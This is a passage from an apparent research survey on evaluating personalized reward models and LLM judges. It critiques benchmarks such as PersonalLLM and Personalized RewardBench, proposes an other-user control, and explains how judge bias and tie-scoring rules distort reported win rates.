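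"Unseen user" can also mean either someone who is absent from training but supplies comparisons at test time, or someone who supplies none at all. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses the first meaning. It divides each person's comparisons into a reference set, from which its method infers the person's preferences, and a target set for testing the method. Because unseen users still supply a reference set, this tests whether a method can adapt quickly to a newcomer. Without a reference set, the model knows nothing about the newcomer and can only apply what people have in common.

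Neither version tests under-represented preferences if researchers choose the unseen users at random. A preference that 5% of annotators hold will appear in about 5% of both training and test users, so the average score mostly reflects common tastes. Researchers have to exclude some or all of the people with the rare preference from the training data and report results for that group separately.

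Country may be a poor way to define such a group, because Zhang and colleagues found that values differed little between countries on everyday prompts. Removing every Indian annotator might change the language and subject matter more than the preferences. Sorting people by their choices would be more direct. A researcher could use some of Community Alignment's shared prompts to find annotators who often disagree with the majority, then test on their choices for other prompts. The two sets of prompts have to be separate because some people will appear to disagree often just by chance.

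A model that predicts the choices of new users from one dataset well may do worse on users from another. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single set of shared preferences to Community Alignment users and tested it on 60 other users from the same dataset. It predicted 66.6% of their choices, compared with 63.8% for the reward model the researchers started from. But when they fitted shared preferences to PRISM and tested them on Community Alignment, accuracy was 59.8%, below the starting model's 63.6% on that test. The datasets differ in their people, questions and way of generating candidates, so we can't tell from this result which difference caused the drop.

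### Simulated users

Real comparisons are expensive, so many researchers simulate the people. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight responses each, all from strong models, so that the choice would depend more on taste than on quality. They scored every response with ten existing reward models and built each simulated user $i$ as a weighted mix of them:

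$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w^i_b\, RM_b(x,y)$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how varied the users are. When $\alpha$ is very small, almost all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the population splits into ten clusters. When $\alpha$ is large, every user weights the reward models almost equally.

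The usual alternative is persona prompting, which tells a model to judge as a person of a given age, profession or background would. Zollo and colleagues found that their simulated mixture users disagreed more than persona-prompted ones. One response won a majority of the mixture users' votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% under persona prompting. At least five of the eight responses won some mixture user's vote on about 60% of prompts, compared with 30% under persona prompting. The second comparison favors the mixtures, because they simulated 1,000 mixture users but only 500 personas, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who picks an unpopular response. They also gave the personas to a reward model, and the personas may have had little effect on its scores.

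More disagreement among simulated users doesn't make them more realistic. Zollo and colleagues offer their benchmark as a way to test methods, and say they don't claim that it depicts human behaviour faithfully. They also compared their simulated users with human answers in OpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions. Agreement with those answers would be only indirect evidence of realism because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it is unclear how general attitudes in surveys translate into preferences between chatbot responses.

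The way PersonalLLM builds its simulated users may also make some methods look better than they are. Lee and colleagues' method, VRF, like other reward factorisation methods, assumes that each person's reward is a non-negative weighted mix of a few shared reward functions. PersonalLLM's users fit that assumption exactly, and never contradict themselves or click carelessly. Lee and colleagues test VRF on PersonalLLM and two other benchmarks. A gain on PersonalLLM shows that VRF can recover a structure it already assumes. Their results on PRISM are better evidence about real people.

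PersonalLLM, as designed, also contains no under-represented preferences. The same $\alpha$ applies to all ten reward models, so each is equally likely to dominate a simulated user's taste. The weights are never negative, so a user can care less about what a reward model scores highly but cannot dislike it. Developers trained all ten reward models to recognise generally good answers, which probably leaves out many of the sharper disagreements between people. A researcher could create a useful test by giving one taste to a smaller share of the users, but that taste would still be based on one of the reward models.

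Simulated users remain common. *PAFO* (2026), which proposes a fairness method for personalised reward models, simulates 100 users as mixtures of reward models and another 500 who each have one of five preference types, with 20 samples per user. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) gives language models reader profiles, has them choose between explanations of fact-checks, and trains a personalised rewriter on their choices. Any errors a model makes when judging as someone else become part of the training data.

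### Personalized RewardBench and the missing profile

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from records of real users. Each of its 2,830 test items has a question, a profile of ten related entries from the user's history, a rubric listing the points this user wants an answer to cover, and two responses. The questions and rubrics come from LaMP-QA, an earlier personalised question-answering dataset. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses, with instructions to follow the rubric in the chosen one and avoid it in the rejected one. A reward model gets an item right if it rates the chosen response above the rejected one.

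The best reported accuracy is 75.94%, for Gemini-3-Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development, and the model averages about 75% across all three domains. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation. But by default they left the user's profile out of the input because, they say, most reward models haven't been trained to use one. A model can't personalise without information about the user, so 75.94% measures how often Gemini-3-Flash rates the chosen response as better without that information.

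If the two responses differed only in personal fit, and personal fit were unrelated to general quality, that judge should be right about half the time. Ma and colleagues claim that personal fit is the only difference, citing human annotators' ratings on a 1-to-5 scale. Each cell below gives the average rating for chosen responses, then for rejected ones.

| Domain | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Fit to rubric |
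|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.84 / 1.46 |
| Lifestyle | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.88 / 1.44 |
| Society and culture | 4.99 / 4.72 | 4.98 / 4.50 | 4.97 / 4.30 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

The chosen and rejected responses clearly differ most in how well they fit the rubric, but the rejected responses also score lower on general quality in all nine comparisons. These quality gaps could matter a lot, because a reward model only has to rank the two responses, and even a small difference can decide which ranks higher. The gap of 0.67 in helpfulness for society and culture could mean that two thirds of the rejected responses lost one point, or that one in six lost four. Some of that gap may come from the rating process, since annotators scored helpfulness with the rubric in view and may have marked a response down twice for ignoring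 it. Ma and colleagues could largely settle how much the quality gaps matter by reporting accuracy on only the pairs with equal quality ratings.

They offer a different explanation for the high accuracy: personal rubrics partly overlap with what everyone wants. In their example, a user with a problem at work wants advice on talking to a supervisor. The chosen response gives that advice, while the rejected one turns to technical matters, and most people would prefer the first. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that many items don't need personalisation. Ma and colleagues argue that the rest do, because Gemini-3-Flash reaches 98 to 99% accuracy when it sees the rubric. That result shows that the labels match the rubrics, but it is weaker evidence of how much of each rubric is personal, and the same model had written the responses from those rubrics.

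Ma and colleagues also ran three checks for shortcuts in style. In the first, they found that the two responses in a pair share much of their vocabulary, but the chosen one shares more words with the rubric. In the second, they trained simple classifiers to tell chosen from rejected responses by style alone. A classifier that used only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" was 65% accurate on arts questions. They take this as a sign that style is not a reliable cue, yet several of the reward models they tested did worse on that domain, and GPT-5.1 reached only 65.45%. Style clearly carries some information about which response is the right one, although the classifier had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own labels, and its test set was small enough for an error of three or four points.

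In the third check, another model paraphrased every response, which changed the reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points. The reward models therefore don't rely mainly on exact wording, but paraphrasing keeps the content, so any difference in helpfulness remains. The scores before paraphrasing also differ from the main results by as much as 6.5 points for the same reward model, perhaps because this check used different items.

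When Ma and colleagues added the profile, the results were mixed. General reward models became less accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned five methods for personalisation and tested them in three domains. Adding the profile helped in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter model but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. This comparison is imperfect because some versions labelled "without profile" still received information about the user and lacked only a written summary of it. A separate "planner", which predicts the rubric from the question and the profile, restored general reward models to their original accuracy and often raised it further. However, much of a rubric can be guessed from the question alone.

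Ma and colleagues also claim that their benchmark predicts which reward models will work best in practice. They compared its ranking of six reward models with the quality of the responses each model selected from 16 candidates. The rank correlation was 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and with six models even a correlation of 0.8 could easily arise by chance. The model that was least accurate on the benchmark was the second best at selecting responses. The correlation is higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but it is weak support for choosing a reward model by its benchmark score.

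The most serious problem is that each pair of responses belongs to one user, so there is no pair for which one person should prefer the first response and another person the second. A model could score 100% without using any information about people, by learning what rubric-following answers tend to look like. To prevent this in their simulated data, Eldagla and colleagues had all their personas judge the same pool of responses. They noted that if each persona had its own responses, one shared rule could detect which response was written for that persona.

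### The other-user control

A simple control separates personalisation from everything else a model might have learned. Fit a model to one person and measure how well it predicts that person's held-out choices. Then predict the same choices with a model fitted to someone else, picked at random. If $A_u(m)$ is the share of user $u$'s held-out comparisons that model $m$ predicts correctly, and $u'$ is the other person, the personal gain is

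$$G_u = A_u(m_u) - A_u(m_{u'})$$

A model fitted to a person's own preferences and a model fitted to a stranger's benefit equally from general quality, tastes that everyone shares and flaws in the data, so these effects cancel when the two models are compared. If the person's own model predicts 72% of their choices and the stranger's model predicts 70% of them, personalisation accounts for two percentage points.

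Eldagla and colleagues applied this control to PRISM and Community Alignment. They started from a reward model that turns each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, $e(x,y)$, and scored responses for user $u$ as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

The columns of $V$ are a few directions shared by all users, $\bar{w}$ is the population's weighting of them, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from that weighting. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a model of only the shared preferences, which gives a second way to see what the personal part adds.

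They first confirmed that the method can find personal preferences when they exist. They created 60 personas with known likes and dislikes across ten concepts, all judging the same 1,200 responses. At least two personas disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. In one run, a single model for all personas predicted 52% of choices, while each persona's own model predicted 91%. A persona's own model beat another persona's by an average of 40 percentage points over four runs.

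On PRISM and Community Alignment, the same difference was about zero. The method predicted Community Alignment choices three points better than the original reward model, but removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The whole gain therefore came from learning what these annotators have in common, though a less careful study might have reported it as successful personalisation. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 or 250 comparisons did not change the result.

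The results for 60 new users show how easily the two can be confused. Eldagla and colleagues kept the shared preferences fixed and learned only $\delta_u$ from a few of each person's comparisons. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Comparisons per new user | Original reward model | Shared preferences only | Shared plus personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
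| 50 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

The personalised model beats the original model in every row, but its personalised part never improves the results and seems to make them slightly worse when data are scarce.

The other-user control also guards against mistakes in the data. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe, an earlier personalisation method, presented chosen responses as ordinary text but put brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones. A model could identify the chosen response from the formatting alone, and accuracy was about 98%. It fell to about 59% when the formatting was fixed. A model fitted to a different user would have done just as well with the faulty formatting, so the control would have shown almost no gain from personalisation and exposed the error.

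People may still have individual preferences, since Kirk and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found plenty of disagreement. Community Alignment varied its candidate responses and gave the same result as PRISM, which counts against the explanation that PRISM's candidates are too alike for tastes to show. Lack of data is another possible explanation, since PRISM users had a median of only 15 held-out comparisons. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposed preferences in PRISM's data and recovered them, with accuracy rising from 54% to 83%. But the planted signal was strong and split users into two groups, and real differences may be fainter and more varied. The reward model behind the scores may also discard the details on which individuals differ, because its developers trained it to predict common preferences.

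Lee and colleagues, by contrast, report that VRF beats a non-personalised reward model on PRISM for both seen and unseen users. They retrained the underlying language model, which might let the model pick up differences that a fixed model misses. But VRF differs from the non-personalised model in several ways, so its lead could also come from learning shared preferences better. Giving VRF another person's reference set would separate the two explanations. The same test would work for Ma and colleagues' planner, which could be given another person's profile with the original question.

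Even with the control in place, the average gain can hide a large benefit to people with under-represented preferences. Suppose 90% of users share one taste, 10% have the opposite taste, and each user's own model predicts 80% of their choices. A model fitted to someone with the opposite taste predicts 20%. A random stranger usually shares the majority's taste, so using a user's own model instead of a stranger's gains 6 points for a majority user and 54 for a minority user, with an average of about 11. If the minority is only 1% of users, its members gain 59 points but the average is 1.2, which could go undetected in a small or noisy test. An average near zero, like the one Eldagla and colleagues found, could therefore still include a large benefit for a very small group. To find such a group, researchers have to report the gain separately for people whose choices often differ from the majority's.

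## Judges that apply someone else's preference

Recorded choices can show whether a reward model predicts what people like, but they can't be used to score a language model's new responses, because nobody has compared those yet. A judge, usually another language model, has to compare them instead. The judge receives the query, two responses and a description of the preference to apply. This description may be a demographic profile, a summary of past behaviour, some earlier choices or a plain instruction such as "prefers helpful but short answers". The judge returns its pick, sometimes with a confidence score.

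### Why agreement with average raters is not enough

Suppose 10% of users hold a rare preference and agree with everyone else on 70% of pairs. A judge that ignores the description and always applies the majority's taste will match 97% of all users' choices, including 70% of the rare group's. But it will be wrong on every pair the test is meant to cover, where the rare preference changes the choice.

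In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare chatbot responses and choose A, B or neutral. They then gave a language model between one and eight of an annotator's earlier choices and asked it to predict that person's later ones. In the roughly one-fifth of cases where the annotator had disagreed with the majority label, the model gave the annotator's answer 36 to 37% of the time, averaged over many set-ups. Random guessing among the three options would score 33%, so this shows only slight skill, though He and colleagues take it as evidence that the model predicts individual preferences, because a judge that follows the consensus would score zero. Accuracy was lower for annotators who departed from the consensus more often, with correlations of −0.46 for judgements of harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness.

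### What a description of the user adds

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, ran an early test of judges that work from a profile. They gave four language models a person's survey profile, a question and two responses, and compared each model's pick with the person's own. GPT-4, the best of the four, matched the person's choice 72.8% of the time in PRISM and 63.5% in OpinionQA, where guessing would give 50%. It reported high certainty on only 120 of the 991 PRISM pairs, and was right on 91% of those.

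The profile may have contributed little to the PRISM figure. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with only the least important item from each profile. When their results for high and low certainty are combined, GPT-4 was right on 72.7% of pairs, the same as with the full profile. Most of its agreement probably came from spotting the response that most people would like better. The profile mattered more on OpinionQA, where cutting it to one item lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 63.4% to 58.8%.

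People do little better with the same information. Dong and colleagues showed OpinionQA profiles to crowd workers, took the majority vote of three, and found 63.3% agreement on 300 questions, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The limit may therefore be the profile rather than the model. For example, knowing that someone is a 40-year-old nurse reveals little about how long they like answers to be.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) reused the 2024 demographic prompt on a harder selection from PRISM. They kept queries that seemed open to personalisation and pairs on which five model judges disagreed strongly. This selection probably explains much of the fall in accuracy from the low 70s to the mid-50s, so the two studies don't show that judges got worse. But the harder pairs are more relevant to rare preferences,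 because in most of them general quality no longer determines which response the user prefers.

The table compares judges with and without information about the user. Each figure is the percentage of choices that the judge matched. Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows and 33% in the others, where neutral was also an option.

| Judge and test | Information added | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
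| Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM | Demographics | 54.4 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM | Selected past choices | 54.4 | 57.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, helpfulness | Eight past choices, with the person's reasons | 50.0 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, harmlessness | Eight past choices, with the person's reasons | 48.2 | 58.1 |

Demographics made no measurable difference to the Llama judge's accuracy, while past choices helped a little. The last two rows come from He and colleagues' recommended set-up, which they picked from the 64 they tried, so a fresh test might show smaller gains. In their version of the other-user control, giving the model a different annotator's examples lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so part of the gain comes from seeing the annotator's own choices. But across all set-ups, the model did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts the annotator's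 most frequent answer.

Richer records don't always help either. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges received the same papers, actions and highlights as the users of a personalised research assistant, plus six worked examples. At predicting which outputs the users liked, they did no better than a rule that always gives the more common answer. The judge in *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) did somewhat better. Given a summary of each of 47 participants' listening history, it caught 66% of the episodes that clashed strongly with their tastes.

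A judge seems to apply a stated preference, such as "wants short answers", more reliably than it infers what a retired teacher would want. In a small check for *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), three annotators who were from Singapore or had lived there for a long time reviewed a judge's verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.63 on whether a response matched a stated value but 0.32 on whether it sounded like the person described.

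### Judging for a group

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that a model can estimate a group's average opinion more easily than any one member's. In that respect, a judge that stands in for a group has an easier task than one that stands in for an individual, but the average can still be wrong in a way that hurts minorities.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open-weight models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on five-point scales. It compared the distribution of each model's ratings, with and without a demographic prompt, with those of real groups. Without a demographic prompt, the models matched White, college-educated raters best. When instruction-tuned models (the kind that chatbots and judges use) were told to rate offensiveness as a Black annotator would, their ratings moved further from those of Black annotators.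 On average, the added distance was equivalent to moving 30% of the model's probability one point in the wrong direction on the scale.

The models seem to have exaggerated a real difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts 0.05 more offensive than the average rater did, but prompting the models for Black annotators' ratings raised the models' ratings by 0.08. Prompting for women's ratings raised them by 0.04, although women's real ratings were almost exactly average. The prompts did harm mostly on offensiveness, and on politeness they left no minority group worse off. The study is only indirect evidence about win rates, because the models rated single texts and each text had about six human ratings. It is still a reason to doubt that adding a group's name to the prompt makes a judge fairer to that group.

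The problem persists in more capable models. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on similar offensiveness ratings. Of three ways to prompt the model, giving it a demographic persona produced the smallest prediction error overall. But with that prompt, its estimate of the average rating from people aged 50 and over was off by 28%.

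### Position, length and self-preference

Some judges favour a response because of where it appears. Suppose a judge picks the first response regardless of content on 20% of pairs and is right on the rest. If a method's response always comes first, a true win rate of 50% is measured as 60%. Random ordering, which Ma and colleagues used for the judges that compare two responses, restores the 50%. But a true win rate of 70% is then measured as 66%, because position still decides the verdict on a fifth of the pairs. Running each pair in both orders shows how often this happens, because those verdicts change when the responses are swapped.

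Occhipinti and colleagues checked for a related bias towards the first answer option, A. Their models chose A less often than human raters did (27.5% against 32.3% of the time), which is reassuring for rating scales. But the researchers never changed the order of the options, and a judge could still favour the first of two full responses.

Length bias is harder to remove. In the earlier example, User 2 has the direction (0.8, −0.6), so the terse response C beats the longer response B by 24 to 20. Suppose the judge is mildly biased toward length, which adds 0.3 to the weight on verbosity. B then scores 0.8 × 70 − 0.3 × 60 = 38 and C scores 0.8 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 36, so the judge picks the wrong response. For a user who wants long answers, with direction (0.8, 0.6), the same bias only widens B's lead.

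This is why length bias distorts results most when the tested preference is about length. If the preference concerned tone, and both systems wrote equally long responses on average, the bias would mostly add noise. But a method that serves User 2 well writes shorter responses, so the bias lowers its win rate whenever it succeeds. For directions that reward length, the same bias raises the win rate of any wordy system. The common remedy of estimating the win rate as if both responses were equally long doesn't work here, because it removes the difference that the user asked for.

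A better approach is to apply the user's preference outside the judge. Researchers can count words to measure length, have the judge score only helpfulness, and combine the two with the user's weights. *APM* (2026) does something similar. Its judge scores how strongly a response shows each trait, and the benchmark then weights those scores by the user's preferences, as in the projected score. The benchmark assigns the signs of the weights at random, so simulated users are as likely to dislike long answers as to like them. A system that ignores the user therefore has an expected score of zero, however biased the judge is, because the bias raises the score for half of the users and lowers it for the other half. The bias cancels only in the average across users, so the score for users who want brevity can still be too low.

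Judges also tend to favour text from their own model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports some self-preference in every judge tested, all of which accept images as well as text. The bias partly extended to related models. In nine of the 12 pairings of a Qwen-based judge with a different Qwen-based model, the judge showed a positive bias towards that model.

A judge that gives high scores to a model from its own family isn't necessarily biased, because that model's responses may be better. To account for this, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has every judge score the same set of systems, excluding the judge's own output. If Qwen judges rate a Qwen model higher than other judges rate the same responses, quality can't explain the difference. The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different family than either system being compared. Self-preference matters less when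 a method and its baseline use the same language model, as in Mao and colleagues' comparison, because it affects both about equally.

### How judge error shrinks a win rate

Let $t$ be the true win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which people with the preference would choose the method's response. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy, and assume there are no ties. The judge reports a win for the method when the method truly wins and the judge is right, or when the method truly loses and the judge is wrong. The observed win rate is therefore

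$$o = a\,t + (1-a)(1-t)$$

Suppose a method has a true win rate of 70% for each of two groups. If the judge is 80% accurate for people with common preferences, their observed rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. If the judge is 60% accurate for people with a rare preference, their observed rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. The method helps both groups equally but looks much weaker for the second.

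Rearranging the formula shows how much of the lead disappears:

$$o - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(t - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A judge with 80% accuracy preserves 60% of the method's lead over an even split, while one with 60% accuracy preserves only 20%. Ryan and colleagues found an accuracy of about 54% for the demographic prompt. At that accuracy, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 51.6%, though accuracy on their disputed pairs may be lower than on ordinary ones.

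If researchers know the accuracy, they can solve for the true rate:

$$t = \frac{o + a - 1}{2a - 1}$$

With $o$ = 54% and $a$ = 60%, the correction gives 70%. The value of $a$ has to be the judge's accuracy for the group in question, since using the 80% from the common preferences would give 57%. The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 200 comparisons, an observed rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. Dividing by 0.2 increases that to 35 points, even if the researchers know the judge's accuracy exactly.

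### When errors favour the majority's taste

The formula above assumes symmetric error, meaning that the judge is as likely to recognise a win for the method as a win for the baseline. A judge that leans towards the majority's taste breaks this assumption. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general version with two accuracies, which they take from a 1978 correction for imperfect medical screening tests. (This is a different team from the developers of VRF.) Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that it applies to win rates too:

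$$o = q_1 t + (1-q_0)(1-t), \qquad t = \frac{o + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Here $q_1$ is the judge's accuracy when people prefer the method's response, and $q_0$ is its accuracy when they prefer the baseline's.

Suppose a method writes responses that suit a rare preference, while its baseline writes what most people like. A judge with the majority's taste might recognise 90% of the baseline's wins but only 50% of the method's. If the method truly wins 70% of comparisons, the observed rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 38%, so the method appears to lose most of them. The symmetric correction, using the judge's overall accuracy of 62%, makes the error worse by giving a "true" win rate of 0%. The general formula gives the correct 70%.

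The same bias can also make a losing method appear to win. If the method writes what most people like and the baseline serves the rare preference, the two accuracies swap, so the judge is right in 90% of the comparisons the method truly wins and 50% of those it truly loses. A method that truly wins only 30% of comparisons then appears to win 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 62%. Adding more comparisons will not fix either result, because it reduces random variation but not the bias.

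Fiedler gives a real example of a reversed result, although it concerns correct answers, not preferences. Two judges graded the biology answers of a Gemma model and a Qwen model on an exam benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. Both judges graded Gemma's answers much less reliably than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both models with one shared estimate of judge error, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other. A correction fitted on one method or group of users can therefore give a less accurate result than no correction when applied to another.

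### Whether to use a judge at all

Every correction needs choices from real people, so researchers could skip the judge and compute the win rate from those choices alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when using the judge still improves the estimate. Their formula implies that, if the two accuracies are equal and human labels are plentiful, the corrected judge gives a more precise result than the same number of direct human labels only when its accuracy is above about 85% and the win rate is not too far from 50%. None of the personalised judges above reaches that accuracy across a whole test, except on one easy dataset in Dong and colleagues' study, where one response plainly matched the profile.

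Judges of general quality often miss it too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, and none was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Their correction removed most of the bias from six models' win rates, and its 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95 to 99% of trials. But those intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to tell a win rate of 54% from one of 62%.

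An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat t = \bar y + \lambda\,(o_{\text{all}} - o_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the win rate on the labelled pairs according to people, and the two $o$ terms are the judge's win rates on the whole test and on the labelled pairs. For example, if $\bar y$ is 66%, the judge's win rates are 58% on the whole test and 56% on the labelled pairs, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the estimate is 67%. The method chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only approach that put Gemma ahead, though by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

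### Validating a judge with members of the group

To check a judge, researchers need people who hold the preference to label a sample of the test pairs. These people should choose the response they themselves prefer, without seeing which system wrote which. Outsiders who read a description are a poor substitute, as the crowd workers with OpinionQA profiles showed. A preference direction has no obvious members, so researchers would have to identify people who hold the preference from their choices on other prompts. If several of them label the same pairs, their agreement also shows how accurate a judge can be expected to be.

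The researchers should then report the judge's agreement separately for each group, and within each group for pairs that the method won and pairs that the baseline won. These two rates are $q_1$ and $q_0$ in the correction. Agreement on pairs where the group and the majority differ is the most informative number and the hardest to measure. If a group differs from the majority on 30% of pairs, 200 labels include only about 60 such pairs, and an accuracy near 50% then has a margin of error of about 13 points. The other-user control also works for judges. If a judge agrees with a group just as often when given a different group's description, the description has no useful effect.

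Mehrotra and colleagues propose a way to allocate a limited number of labels. Their method collects a few at random, trains a model to predict which demographic groups the judge gets most wrong, and collects more labels from those groups. It then weights the labels so that the extra sampling does not distort the estimates. For offensiveness, this gave people aged 50 and over about 26 labels on average instead of 22, and the error in their estimated rating was 5.2%, against 5.6% with uniform sampling. However, the average error across age groups rose from 3.9% to 6.0%, so the method slightly improved the estimate for the hardest group but made estimates for the other groups worse overall.

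Finally, a second judge from another model family should repeat the whole test, as Mao and colleagues did for Robust Preference Selection. If the two judges disagree about which system wins, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because models from different families can share a bias toward the majority's preferences. Fiedler's two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, came from different developers, but the raw verdicts of both put the wrong model ahead by almost the same margin.

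## From pairwise verdicts to a win rate with an error bar

A judge compares two responses at a time, and researchers combine thousands of its verdicts into one win rate. To do this, they decide how to count ties, how to handle cases where the judge changes its pick because the responses are shown in a different order, and what counts as a separate comparison. These decisions can change the win rate by ten points even when the verdicts stay the same.

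### Scoring ties and inconsistent verdicts

For each test prompt, the researchers generate one response from the method and one from the baseline, giving both systems the same prompt and the same stated preference. They show the pair to the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and combine the two verdicts into a win, a tie or a loss for the method. Prompt $i$ then gets a score $s_i$ of 1, ½ or 0. The win rate is the average score over $n$ prompts, where $W$ is the number of wins and $T$ the number of ties:

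$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = \frac{W + T/2}{n}$$

Counting a tie as half a win is useful because a system compared with itself then gets a win rate of 50% on average, and the win rates of the two systems always add up to 100%.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, tested methods that choose among a language model's candidate responses. Their judge saw each pair of responses in both orders and had to answer A or B each time. A response won only if the judge picked it in both orders, and every other pair counted as a draw. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, also had each pair judged in both orders, but they allowed ties. They discarded every pair on which the two verdicts disagreed, then divided the wins by the number of remaining pairs, including ties. A tie therefore lowers the win rate as much as a loss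 does. Researchers can also drop both ties and inconsistent pairs and divide wins by wins plus losses.

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs in both orders. It picks the method both times on 80 pairs and the baseline both times on 50. It declares a tie both times on 30 and gives inconsistent verdicts on the other 40.

| Rule | Calculation for the method | Method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties and inconsistent pairs count as half a win | (80 + 35) / 200 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
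| Ties and inconsistent pairs dropped | 80 / 130 | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Inconsistent pairs discarded, ties kept in the total | 80 / 160 | 50.0% | 31.3% |

The 50% in the last row is the easiest to misread. The method won 80 pairs and lost 50, but the rate looks like a draw. Under the rule that Huo and colleagues use, the break-even point depends on the number of ties and is about 41% here, so readers need both systems' rates to see which is ahead.

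Published results can shift just as much depending on how draws are counted. Hosseini and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with human-preferred reference answers. After fine-tuning, the model won 14% of comparisons, drew 55% and lost 31%. Its win rate is 41.5% under their rule, which counts a draw as half a win, and 31.1% if draws are dropped. Best-of-Nash, their method for selecting among 64 candidates from the untuned model, won 29%, drew 43% and lost 28%, a win rate of about 51% under either rule. Its lead over the fine-tuned model is therefore 9 percentage points when draws count as half and 20 when they are dropped.

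The judge could not declare a tie, so every draw in that test was a pair on which it changed its pick when the order changed. This happened on more than half of the fine-tuned model's pairs, even though the judge was instructed to ignore the order.

The best rule for inconsistent verdicts depends on which pairs produce them. The judge in the earlier example always picks the first response on 20% of pairs and is right on the rest. If the method truly wins 70% of both the consistent and the inconsistent pairs, dropping the inconsistent ones gives the correct 70%, while counting each as half a win gives 66%. But order probably matters most when the two responses are about equally good. If people would split evenly on the inconsistent pairs and the method wins 70% of the others, the true rate is 66%, and dropping the inconsistent pairs overstates it. Half a win is therefore the safer default,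 and publishing the raw counts lets readers apply another rule.

Ties are especially common when the two systems share a language model and often return nearly the same response. If a method changes the response on only 20% of prompts and wins 70% of those, its win rate is 54% with ties counted as half a win and 70% with ties dropped. Only the 54% describes what a user would get over all prompts, since the 70% leaves out every prompt where the method didn't change the response. If a paper reports a win rate without saying how it handled ties, readers can't tell a large effect from a small one.

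The rule can change which of two methods looks better. If method P wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 60 and loses 10, it scores 60% with ties as half a win and 75% with ties dropped. If method Q wins 60, ties 10 and loses 30, it scores 65% and 67%. Dropping pairs also leaves each method with a different set of prompts. Huo and colleagues compared language models they had trained with ten different reward models, so each of their ten win rates may cover different prompts.

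### What the case for win rates assumes

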